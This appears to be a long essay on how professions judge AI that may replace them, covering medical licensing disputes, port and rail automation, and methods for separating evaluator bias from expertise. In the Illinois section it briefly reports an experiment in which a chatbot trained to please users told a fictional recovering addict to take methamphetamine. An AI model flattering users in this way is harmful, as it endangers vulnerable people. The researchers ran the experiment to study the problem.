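Suppose the doctor corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, supervision helps as long as the doctor spoils fewer than about 5.6% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, that limit falls to about one right answer in 2,000. Researchers can measure all three rates, but they will differ from task to task, so a general rule for or against a doctor in the loop is unlikely to be correct. The formula also counts every error equally, even though a doctor who catches one fatal mistake and adds three trivial ones has probably helped.

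The essay's critics mostly objected to applying results from simulated cases to real patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine. Emanuel largely agreed when Southwick interviewed him, and blamed the shortage of real-world studies on a lack of rules for liability, regulation and payment. He has a point, because regulators are reluctant to permit autonomous care without real-world evidence, and researchers can't collect much of that evidence until someone permits such care.

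The physician Sumant Ranji raised a deeper objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, and have often found that better scores did not make patients healthier. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The trial is a good reason to distrust process scores, but it is weaker evidence against the essay, because the Kenyan system advised clinicians rather than treating patients itself, and the essay predicts that such hybrids will disappoint.

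Whyte replied that some of the studies were simulations and not blinded experiments (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). This objection is about capability, and a good trial could answer it. But Whyte also wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks. But medicine is not a collection of tasks" (quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*), and told Axios that simply performing a diagnostic test is not practising medicine. If so, no score on a list of tasks could show that AI can practise medicine. Whyte may be right that a doctor's work is more than the sum of its tasks, but then the AMA needs to name an outcome, such as deaths or missed cancers, that the rest of the work would affect.

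### Who gains from the verdict

Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Neal Khosla posted that Curai's founding mission was "proving AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine". When the essay came out, Vinod Khosla posted "Game mostly over for human doctors vs. AI?" Khosla Ventures put the essay's opening on its website. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings, according to The Medical Republic.

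The Medical Republic, an Australian news site for doctors, also found that JAMA's press release had called the essay, an opinion piece, a "peer-reviewed study", and that Forbes and Khosla Ventures then described it as research. The mislabelling matters more than the investments, because readers who mistake an argument for a new experiment will give it too much weight. But the article, whose readers are doctors and so also have a stake, spends nearly all its length on the authors' interests and almost none on the quality of their studies.

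The AMA does too, and it also owns the codes that US doctors use to bill insurers. epocrates observes that reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician, and the AMA will have a say in whether one is created.

The dispute grew in September, after politicians joined in. On 29 September the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit in Washington that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which a doctor with six minutes cannot read. Kennedy added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. An OpenAI sales executive said much the same on stage, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the event's sponsors.

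The next day the AMA and five specialty bodies, representing family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians, internists and surgeons, issued the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). They named no one, but objected to portraying AI as inherently better informed than physicians, because such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". Neither reason bears on whether the claims are true. The groups also wrote that physicians judge patients in context and take responsibility for their care. Researchers could test the first claim, which is about capability, while the second is about accountability. The groups did not answer Kennedy's point about the thousand-page record, which is probably the easiest of these claims to check.

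Malpractice law can also make doctors wary of following AI. In February, Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said on a podcast that a doctor who departs from the standard of care to follow AI, and harms the patient, has by definition violated that standard. If the patient does well, nobody sues. Anderson expected this imbalance to slow adoption, but thought AI would eventually become the standard of care.

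### Licences

A licensing rule can make an AI's test results irrelevant. In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. In the headline of its announcement, the AMA told readers not to call AI "doctor". The AMA can lobby the states but has no power to bind them.

In the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution from earlier in 2026, the physician Roxanne Tyroch asked the association to draft model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Tyroch also wanted to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The resolution cites no errors by AI, and its preamble credits AI with helping rural doctors offer care similar to that in cities. Tyroch was alarmed that others were moving to let AI practise independently. They included the sponsors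 of a bill in Congress on prescribing by AI, the state of Utah, and the Cicero Institute. Cicero, a Texas policy group founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, had written a model law for autonomous AI providers.

Existing AMA policy, which the resolution reprints, also affects how others assess AI. The association wants a "qualified human" to intervene at specified points in clinical decisions, and defines that human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. It wants specialty societies, clinical experts and informaticists to set the standards for AI in their own fields. It would make insurers' payment depend on high-quality clinical evidence, which is sensible, but also on "alignment with clinical decision-making that is familiar to physicians". A system that reached better diagnoses by a method unfamiliar to physicians would fail that second condition.

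Other AMA demands would help any honest evaluator. The association asks developers to disclose their training data, external validation and conflicts of interest, and it opposes paying for systems whose contracts forbid users from discussing flaws. In October 2026 it published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as give advice. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the framework requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. The November policy would deny AI a physician's licence whatever the evidence, but it does not necessarily contradict the framework, since a system could earn authority over some tasks without a licence.

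Illinois has gone further with a law that took effect in August 2025. It bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative and supporting work. The state's professional regulator backed the law, as did the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, many of whose members are therapists. Supporters could point to real failures. In one much-repeated example, from an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot told a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. The researchers had trained the chatbot to please its users in order to show how such training goes wrong. In a trial that Heinz and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, adults with depression who used a purpose-built chatbot called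 Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored Therabot's messages, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot is safe on its own. Neither result would change what Illinois allows, because the law sets no level of performance at which the ban would lapse.

Utah took the opposite course, granting permission in stages and collecting evidence on capability as it went. Under a state pilot announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic may use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor's approval each time. Controlled substances are excluded, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI proceeds alone. Doctronic told the state that its AI had agreed with clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure is the company's own, measures agreement with clinicians, who can be wrong, and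 covers urgent care rather than renewals. The checks on early renewals should be more informative because they cover the task the AI will do. But they depend on doctors' judgement, and 250 cases will probably miss an error that occurs once in a thousand. The AMA warned of serious risks to patients if doctors were left out.

### When a board is made up of competitors

US law partly restrains professions from using licensing boards against rivals. The leading case, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), was about teeth whitening. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Around 2003, people who weren't dentists began whitening teeth in shopping centres and salons for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to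 customers. The board then sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners to stop or warning that they were practising dentistry illegally, and the whiteners left the market.

The board argued that it was protecting the public, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found extensive evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board also claimed immunity as a state agency, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a state acting as a state. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market. The dissenters argued that states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners for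 more than a century, and that a state agency remained a state agency whoever sat on it.

The ruling would matter if a medical board dominated by doctors ordered an AI company to stop practising medicine without a licence. Unless the state actively supervised the board, the board would have to defend itself under antitrust law, where merely asserting that the AI was dangerous would carry little weight. The ruling does not affect Illinois's ban, because a legislature is the state and needs no supervisor. It also does not stop the AMA from lobbying for such bans, since the law protects petitions to government even when the petitioner wants to exclude a competitor. Much of the profession's current effort is aimed at legislatures, so the ruling does not restrain it.

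### Examining AI like a doctor

In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It describes a "competency assessment" inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. A device would first be tested on benchmarks outside the clinic, then in a clinical stage to confirm that it performs as intended. Monitoring after launch would depend on the risk. According to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the FDA would judge risk by how autonomously a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A health score that a doctor reads would rank low, and a system that acts on its own conclusions would rank high.

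FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not commit the agency to anything. It states that it is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for such a scheme. The comment period closed on 19 October.

Examining AI the way doctors are examined has the advantage of putting capability first, but a medical exam is weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person. The exam covers a small part of what a doctor needs to know. It works because a person who can answer its questions has also spent years on wards and can usually do many things the exam left out. An AI system may answer every question and still fail at something no medical student would get wrong. The clinical stage is meant to catch such failures, so it will have to be broader for AI than for doctors.

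The standard of comparison matters as much as the questions. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the proposal would compare devices with average clinicians. A device that passes by that standard might fail if compared with the best specialist. A profession could reasonably ask for the higher standard, and a developer could reasonably reply that most patients never see the best specialist.

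In its October response, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. This is close to the FDA's own framework but fits awkwardly with a categorical rule on licences. The two positions are compatible if the FDA decides what a device can do and the states decide who is a doctor. However, the FDA could then authorise a device that no state allows to practise medicine.

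The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a network of "assurance laboratories" to evaluate health AI. Its founders included the Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford, and Microsoft and Google were among its early members. In 2024 Republican members of Congress objected that large hospital systems and technology companies would be testing products that competed with their own. Two federal officials stepped down as non-voting members of CHAI's board that year. CHAI drafted rules requiring laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest. In October 2025 Politico reported that the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, had rejected the idea that CHAI spoke for the government and had accused it of favouring incumbents.

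The interests of doctors and developers overlap at CHAI. A teaching hospital employs physicians, buys AI, and may sell AI that it built itself. It could gain from a strict test that keeps small companies out and from a lenient one for its own product. The objectors had a stake too, since start-ups that complain about incumbents would often prefer no test at all. Disclosing these conflicts does not remove them. The dispute over CHAI was about who would produce the evidence that others use to decide questions of capability and permission.

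### Two studies of the same docks

Port employers and dockworkers have argued about automation for decades. In a 2008 contract, the ILWU, the dockworkers' union on the US West Coast, accepted employers' right to automate. By 2022, when the two sides were negotiating again, two terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated much of their container handling. Each side commissioned a study of these terminals.

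The employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, paid for *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (2022), by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry. They found that paid hours for union members at the two automated terminals had grown 31.5% since 2015, compared with 13.9% at the ports' other terminals. The union paid for *Someone Else's Ocean* (2022), by the Economic Roundtable, a Los Angeles research group. The Roundtable estimated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021.

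Both findings can be true. Nacht and Henry measured how hours changed over time, and hours rise when a terminal attracts more cargo, as these did during the pandemic import boom. The Economic Roundtable estimated how many more people the terminals would have employed without the machines. The employers' figure doesn't show that automation creates work, because cargo may have moved to these terminals from others that then needed fewer people. The union's figure depends on the assumption that the terminals would have handled about as much cargo by conventional means. Each sponsor could get a favorable finding without falsifying anything, by choosing which question the researchers answered.

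The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD and less partisan than either side, concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. That supports dockworkers who doubted the promised speed. But employers also care about cost, and an automated terminal can be cheaper to run even if it is no faster.

The International Longshoremen's Association struck ports on the East and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024, with automation among the main issues. The contract its members ratified the following February bars fully automated equipment until 2030. The union wanted to protect jobs, and its argument did not depend on the machines being bad at moving containers. It was fairly open that the dispute was mainly about whether ports should be allowed to use them.

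### Inspecting railway track

Track inspection is a harder case because both sides have real evidence about detection. Federal rules have long required people to inspect busy main lines visually, usually twice a week. US freight railways also run automated systems, mounted on locomotives or wagons, which use lasers and other sensors to check the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails and whether one rail sits too low. Because these systems measure the track under the weight of a moving train, they can reveal a weakness that a person walking the line would not see.

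The railways' data come mainly from trials, the best known at BNSF. The companies reported that automated runs found far more geometry defects than visual inspectors, and that such defects declined over the trial even as inspectors went out less often. The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, the union that represents track workers, answered that geometry is only part of the job. Its members also look for rotten ties, loose or missing fastenings, blocked drainage and overgrown vegetation, and the geometry systems cannot detect most of these problems until they distort the track.

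The railways count how many defects are found of the kinds their machines measure, while the union counts how many kinds of defect an inspection can find. A machine could do much better on the first count and worse on the second, and both results would be correct. The public needs to know how many derailments each mix of inspections would prevent, but derailments on well-kept main lines are so rare that a trial on a few routes can't show this with much confidence.

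The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, at first refused to let BNSF extend its trial to more routes, but in 2023 a federal appeals court found the refusal arbitrary. The railways' trade association later asked to cut visual inspections to two a month wherever automated systems ran. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported, the agency allowed a cut to one a week. It also required repairs within 24 hours, when the railways had wanted up to three days. The detection evidence supports using visual and automated inspection together, as the compromise does, but is much less useful for judging whether one visual inspection a week is enough. The dispute was about what the machines could do as well as what the railways should be allowed to do, and the union's evidence about what the machines miss probably made the final rule safer than the one the railways requested.

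### Practitioners who welcome AI

A profession can oppose autonomous AI while its members use AI every day. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians published in 2026, 81% said they used AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors refuse to see what AI can do. But Southwick lists the common uses as documenting conversations, finding research and helping to prepare patients for discharge. Doctors who use AI for these tasks may still underrate it at diagnosis, as Cordasco and colleagues would predict. The survey also suits the AMA, which argues that AI works best as a doctor's assistant. Of the physicians surveyed, 85% also wanted a say in whether their practice adopts AI.

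Some unions have taken money from AI companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an academy to train teachers in AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union argued that teachers should help decide how AI enters classrooms, and that somebody had to pay for the training. It now has conflicting interests, because its members could lose work to a good AI tutor while its academy relies on companies that want schools to buy one. Its assessments of classroom AI could therefore be too negative or too positive.

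## How can bias be told apart from expertise?

A track worker who gives an automated inspection system a low mark may be protecting a job or may have noticed rotten ties that the lasers missed. A single low mark is consistent with either explanation, but bias and expertise produce different patterns over many marks.

### A model of grant review

One of the clearest ways to tell bias from expertise comes from a study of research funding. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied the committees of scientists that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A scientist who reviews an application in her own field understands it better than her colleagues do, but she may also want her field to get more money.

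In Li's model, each application has a true quality, *Q*, which nobody can observe. A reviewer gets an imperfect signal of *Q* and advises the committee whether to fund the application. The signal is more precise when the application is in her own field. The committee gains *Q* if it funds the application and *U*, the value of its next best option, if it doesn't. A reviewer who wanted only what the committee wants would recommend funding whenever her best estimate of *Q* was above *U*. But in her own field she also gains a private payoff, *B*, from every approval, so she recommends funding whenever

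estimate of *Q* > *U* − *B*

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, *U* is 70 and *B* is 5. The reviewer then recommends every application in her field that she estimates at more than 65. The committee knows about her bias but hears only a yes or a no, so it can't tell an estimate of 66 from one of 95. If *B* is small, the committee does best to follow her advice anyway, because the benefit of her better information outweighs the harm of an occasional undeserved grant. Once *B* passes a certain size, the committee ignores her advice on her own field and makes no use of her knowledge.

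Expertise and bias have different effects on who gets funded. A reviewer with a more precise signal recommends more of the good applications and fewer of the bad ones. A biased reviewer is more generous to all applications in her field, whatever their quality. In simplified form,

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × *Q* + *β* × *R* + *γ* × *R* × *Q*

where *R* is 1 if the application is in the reviewer's field and 0 if it isn't. Bias appears in *β*, which raises or lowers the chance of funding by the same amount at every level of quality. Expertise appears in *γ*, which measures how much more closely funding follows quality when the reviewer knows the field. The full equation also adjusts for how selective the committee is, since a stricter cutoff changes the relationship between quality and funding too.

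Unequal treatment of equally good applications therefore doesn't prove bias. In the model, the average application isn't worth funding, so a committee with only vague evidence about a good one will tend to turn it down. A reviewer who knows the field can vouch for it with more confidence, so the committee will fund it more often, even if she gains nothing personally.

### What the grant committees did

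To estimate *β* and *γ*, a researcher needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reviewers' verdict. Citations to grant-funded work won't do, because unfunded applicants would have none. But the NIH's standard project grant requires such strong preliminary results that scientists often publish the proposed work even if they don't get the money. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft, Li (2013) therefore looked for papers by the same applicant, on the same topic, that appeared within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She matched topics by comparing the words in the application's title with those in the papers' titles and abstracts, then counted how often other scientists later cited the papers. Among applications with the same score, funded and unfunded ones had about the same measured quality, so the grants themselves don't seem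 to have distorted the measure.

She also needed reviewers who differed in influence but had similar knowledge. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come in when needed. Their scientific records are similar, but permanent members have more say. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She then compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, two applicants who had each been cited by two members were probably about equally good, but if one was cited by two permanent members and the other by two temporary members, the first had more influential reviewers close to her work.

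The data covered 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. On average, about 21% scored well enough for funding, and each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised that chance by about half a percentage point. The weakest quarter of applications showed no detectable effect. For applications that led to papers among the most cited 1%, the chance rose by 2.1 percentage points, from 28.2%. A reviewer with both bias and expertise would produce this pattern. Her generosity would raise the scores of weak and strong applications alike, while her expertise would lower the scores of weak ones and raise those of strong ones.

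Li estimated that bias raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points for each permanent member who had cited them, whatever the quality of the application. The effect of expertise was larger. Committees were about twice as responsive to quality in the fields of their permanent members. An increase in quality of one standard deviation, or 51 citations, raised the chance of funding by 1.6 percentage points for an applicant cited by one permanent member, and by 0.7 points for an applicant cited by one temporary member.

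Li then calculated what would have happened if the committees had treated applicants close to permanent members as strangers, which would have removed both the bias and the expertise. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have earned roughly 3% fewer citations. She concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she said that getting reviewers' information without their conflicts of interest is "a much harder problem".

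The calculation leaves out a harm that Li raised in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013). A scientist who expects reviewers to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research or her application. A company might likewise never build a diagnostic system if it expects doctors to reject it however good it is.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If scientists cite famous colleagues because they are famous, reviewers who favour famous colleagues will look like good judges, and the estimate of bias will be too low. AI evaluations have a similar problem whenever the profession that judges a system also supplies the standard of correctness, because a bias shared by the whole profession won't show up in the results.

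### When the expert is a rival

The scientists in Li's data were mostly generous to work close to their own, although she allowed in her 2013 draft that reviewers might mark down applicants they saw as competitors. A profession judging a machine that could replace it is more like a reviewer judging a competitor, so its *B* would be negative. This adapts the model, and the NIH data don't test it.

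If *U* is 70 and *B* is −5, a doctor recommends an AI system only when she estimates its quality at more than 75. Systems between 70 and 75 deserve approval but don't get it. Knowledge and bias against AI both lower a doctor's marks for bad systems, so those marks reveal little about whether she is biased. Marks for good systems are better evidence, because knowledge raises them and bias lowers them.

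Suppose an AI system has made 100 good diagnoses and 100 bad ones, and three judges accept or reject each one. Two of the judges are experts who are equally skilled at telling good diagnoses from bad, but one applies a stricter standard because she has a stake.

| Judge | Good diagnoses accepted | Bad diagnoses accepted | Mistakes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no stake | 70 | 30 | 60 |
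| Expert with no stake | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Expert with a stake against AI | 78 | 4 | 26 |

If the test had contained only the bad diagnoses, the neutral expert would have accepted 10 while the outsider accepted 30, and the expert would have looked prejudiced. If it had contained only the good ones, the biased expert would have accepted more than the outsider and looked fair. Her bias is visible only when she is compared with an equally skilled expert who has no stake. Replacing her with the outsider to remove that bias would more than double the mistakes, though if her bias were strong enough, the outsider would be the better judge.

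There is evidence that experts can be harsher on familiar work for reasons other than rivalry. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) describes a blinded-review experiment in which reviewers gave harsher marks to proposals closer to their own field. One possible reason is that specialists and non-specialists notice different things in the same proposal. This result is the reverse of what Li found at the NIH, so we can't safely infer the direction of an expert's bias from her closeness to the work.

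In the model, a committee will stop listening to a reviewer whose *B* is large and positive, because her yes is weak evidence. But if the committee would reject a system without any advice, it has no reason to stop listening to a hostile reviewer, such as a rival. Her no doesn't change its decision, and her yes is unusually convincing. Doctors would therefore keep their influence over a medical board that rejects AI unless they vouch for it, however biased against AI they were. If the board approved AI by default, it would disregard a no from sufficiently hostile doctors.

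### Blinded and labelled ratings

The most direct test for bias is to have people rate the same work with and without knowing who produced it. Researchers can have doctors rate a mix of AI and human work without labels, as evaluators did in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. They can then show the same work to other doctors, chosen at random, with truthful labels. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a similar design in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, varying the apparent race and gender of NIH applicants while keeping the proposals the same. They found little effect on the reviews.

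For AI, the *label effect* is

*D* = (AI labelled − AI blinded) − (human labelled − human blinded)

where each term is an average rating. The second bracket matters because any label might change how people rate. Doctors might be kinder, for example, when they know that a colleague wrote something. Suppose that doctors rate discharge summaries out of 10, with these results:

| Author of the summary | Blinded | Labelled | Change |
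|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.8 | 6.0 | −0.8 |
| Human | 6.5 | 6.6 | +0.1 |

Then *D* = (6.0 − 6.8) − (6.6 − 6.5) = −0.9. Without labels, the doctors rated the AI's summaries 0.3 points higher than the human ones, and with labels they rated them 0.6 points lower. If the unlabelled ratings are right, a hospital that used only the labelled ratings would choose the wrong author.

A low *D* shows that the label changed the marks, but the blinded marks could still be too high or too low for other reasons. For example, doctors who can't recognise a certain kind of error will miss it with or without a label. Researchers should also report the label's effect on marks for AI work separately from its effect on marks for colleagues' work, since a *D* of −0.9 could come entirely from leniency towards colleagues, with no penalty for AI.

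The study also has to be large enough. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of *σ* and there are *n* ratings in each of *k* groups, or cells, the variance of a quantity made by adding and subtracting the *k* averages is *kσ*²/*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *Δ* with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the researchers need about

*n* = 7.85 × *k* × *σ*² / *Δ*²

ratings in each cell, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. *D* has four cells. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a *D* of −0.9 takes 7.85 × 4 × 4 / 0.81, or about 155 ratings per cell and 620 altogether.

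These ratings must be independent, and 155 ratings from a handful of doctors aren't, because a doctor who rates one summary harshly usually rates the others harshly too. If each doctor rates ten summaries in the same cell, and the correlation between one doctor's ratings is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many ratings, or about 434 per cell. Giving every doctor some summaries from all four cells avoids most of this increase, since a harsh doctor then lowers all four averages. But a doctor who sees labels on some summaries and not on others may guess what the study is about and try to look fair.

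### How the label test fails

Blinding fails if raters recognise AI by its style. AI writing often has patterns of phrasing, layout and length that regular users learn to spot. A doctor who recognises the AI in the blinded cell may mark it down just as she would if it were labelled. Her prejudice then affects the blinded ratings too, so subtracting those ratings removes it from the result. If half the doctors recognise every author and react as they would to a label, the *D* of −0.9 shrinks to −0.45. A study could then find a small label effect even though the profession has a large bias.

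Researchers can check for this by asking each doctor, after she rates a summary, who she thinks wrote it. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked. Researchers should compare the guesses with the real authors, not with the ratings, because a doctor who dislikes a summary may guess "AI" for that reason alone. They can also edit all the summaries into one format, but this may remove a real strength, such as a clearer layout, or repair a fault.

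A label can be fair evidence when a rater can't check everything, so not every label effect is prejudice. Suppose a summary contains 20 statements and a doctor has time to check two against the patient's record. If the AI gets 5% of statements wrong and her colleagues get 1% wrong, the 18 unchecked statements contain 0.9 errors on average in an AI summary and 0.18 in a colleague's. Even if both statements she checked were correct, she has good reason to give the AI summary a lower mark.

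Whether this is fair depends on the accuracy of the error rates she assumes, which go out of date quickly. A doctor may have had good reason to distrust an AI system she used two years ago, but the one she is judging now may be very different. To find out how much of the label effect is reasonable caution, researchers can give some raters the time and records to check every statement, and give others the current error rates for both kinds of author. If the label effect disappears when raters can check everything, they were mostly using the label as a substitute for checking. If it persists, prejudice is a better explanation, although some raters may be judging whether AI *should* write summaries rather than how good the summaries are.

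### Human work hidden among AI work

Researchers can also tell doctors that they are rating AI work but include some human work. If a human summary averages 6.6 when doctors know that a person wrote it and 5.9 when they think AI did, faults in AI writing can't explain the difference, because the text is the same and no AI wrote it. The raters' comments can also show bias, for example if a doctor says that a summary "lacks clinical judgement" when told it is AI work, but praises the same summary under the name of the colleague who wrote it.

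Mixing unlabeled human work in with the AI's also shows whether raters hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. If doctors reject 20% of the AI's summaries and 20% of those written by their colleagues, the AI is no worse than their colleagues by the doctors' own standard.

This test shares some weaknesses with the labelled one. A doctor who can't check everything can reasonably treat a label as evidence, even if it is false, so a lower mark for hidden human work doesn't prove that she is prejudiced. The test also measures how doctors treat human writing that they believe to be AI writing, which may differ from how they treat actual AI writing. If AI summaries contain errors that no doctor would make, hidden human work won't show how well the raters find them. Finally, the test relies on deception. Doctors who learn about it may suspect every later study, so it probably works best when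 researchers tell them in advance that some of the stated authors may be false.

The same test works for developers. A company's staff can rate a mixed set of answers, some of which are labelled as their own system's but come from a competitor's. If those answers get better marks under the company's name, the staff too are biased toward their own interests.

### Raters with more and less stake

Neither of these tests shows what causes a label effect. Practitioners may rate AI lower because it threatens their income, but people with no stake may also dislike the idea of a machine writing about patients. Comparing the two groups helps separate these causes. Suppose practitioners show the *D* of −0.9 above, and outsiders who rate the same summaries show −0.5. The outsiders' −0.5 can't be due to a stake in medical work, so at most the remaining −0.4 is due to the practitioners' stake.

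It could easily be less than that. Practitioners also differ from outsiders in their training, experience with earlier AI systems and knowledge of AI errors, all of which might make the label matter more to them. "At most" also assumes that no difference works in the opposite direction. Practitioners can check more of a summary than outsiders can, so they should need the label less. If so, their greater knowledge could be offsetting part of the effect of their stake, which would then be more negative than −0.4.

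Detecting the difference also takes a much bigger study, because the comparison has eight cells, four for each group, and the effect is less than half as large. The formula gives 7.85 × 8 × 4 / 0.16, or about 1,570 independent ratings per cell and more than 12,500 in all. With 155 ratings per cell, researchers would have about a 14% chance of detecting a real difference of −0.4. A study of ordinary size that finds no difference between doctors and outsiders is therefore weak evidence that stakes don't matter.

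The ideal outsider is as skilled as the practitioner and has nothing to lose, but few such people exist. A pharmacist can check the drugs in a discharge summary but not the diagnosis. A radiologist asked to judge an AI dermatologist has less at stake than a dermatologist but also knows less about skin. Following Li's comparison of permanent and temporary reviewers, researchers could instead look within the profession for people with similar knowledge but different positions. Partners and trainees in a law firm have different stakes but also different amounts of experience. Salaried doctors and doctors paid per consultation might be a closer match. Before comparing their opinions of AI, researchers could test both groups on cases with known answers to check that they are equally good at finding errors.

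Researchers can also assign stakes at random, as Babcock and colleagues did in their bargaining experiment. A hospital could truthfully tell a randomly chosen half of its doctors that their ratings will help decide whether it buys a system, and ask the other half to rate the system for research only. Differences in knowledge between the halves would average out. But this would measure only the effect of having a stake in that particular purchase. Any bias that comes from being a doctor, or from having spent years learning to diagnose, would be the same in both halves.

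### Comparison with later outcomes

All the tests so far compare opinions with other opinions, but later events can show whether a low mark was justified. If doctors predict that an AI system will miss cancers, researchers can record the prediction and later count how many the system missed.

The best-developed examples come from grant review. Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that, among funded projects, a review score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The panels' scores therefore predicted later results, even after the researchers allowed for each applicant's record and institution.

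Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, had individual reviewers' scores, which Li and Agha did not. They studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of research, and measured each reviewer's expertise by how closely the reviewer's publications resembled the proposal. Experts' scores strongly predicted how well funded projects did, but scores from reviewers with little knowledge of the topic did not. Prestigious reviewers, those who had published in *Science* or *Nature*, had more influence on decisions but didn't predict any better.

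The experts were generally accurate when they gave a proposal their worst marks but made large errors when they gave it their best, which suggests that they overrated work in their own area. Franzoni and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including strategic support for their own field, but didn't test them. If a stake in the field was the cause, a profession judging a rival machine would show the reverse pattern, with accurate praise and unreliable criticism. A doctor's favourable verdict on AI would then be more credible than an unfavourable one, but this extrapolates from a setting where the experts' interests favoured praise rather than criticism.

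Outcome data are seriously incomplete because they usually exist only for what somebody approved. Franzoni and colleagues had no results for rejected proposals and had to correct for this statistically, using reviewers' workload as a source of chance variation in who got funded. Similarly, when a profession keeps an AI system out of use, there is no record of what the system would have done. If doctors judge a system too harshly and reject it, nobody finds out, so their record contains only the mistakes they made by being too lenient.

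Hospitals can fill part of this gap by running a system silently. The AI makes its diagnosis in the background, the doctors treat the patient without seeing it, and researchers later compare both diagnoses with what the patient turned out to have. This works for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a patient had a blood clot. It works less well for treatment, because nobody can observe how the patient would have fared on the AI's advice. Outcomes are also slow to appear, and the maker may have replaced the system by then. A five-year follow-up could show that doctors underrated the old system, but it would reveal little about the AI now on sale.

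### When conclusions follow affiliation

The easiest test for bias requires no new ratings. Researchers collect existing reports and check whether their conclusions depend on who wrote them. One well-studied medical example is advice on whether women in their forties at average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms, which are X-rays that screen for the disease. Expert panels read much the same evidence and reached different conclusions.

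*Conflicting guidelines for screening mammography*, by Burda, Holmer and colleagues, examined 12 guidelines with 178 physician authors. All five guidelines with at least one radiologist among their authors recommended routine screening, compared with three of the seven without one. Primary care physicians made up 38% of the authors on panels that recommended routine screening and 90% on panels that didn't. For each additional recent publication on breast disease by the lead author, the odds of a recommendation to screen were 2.3 times as high.

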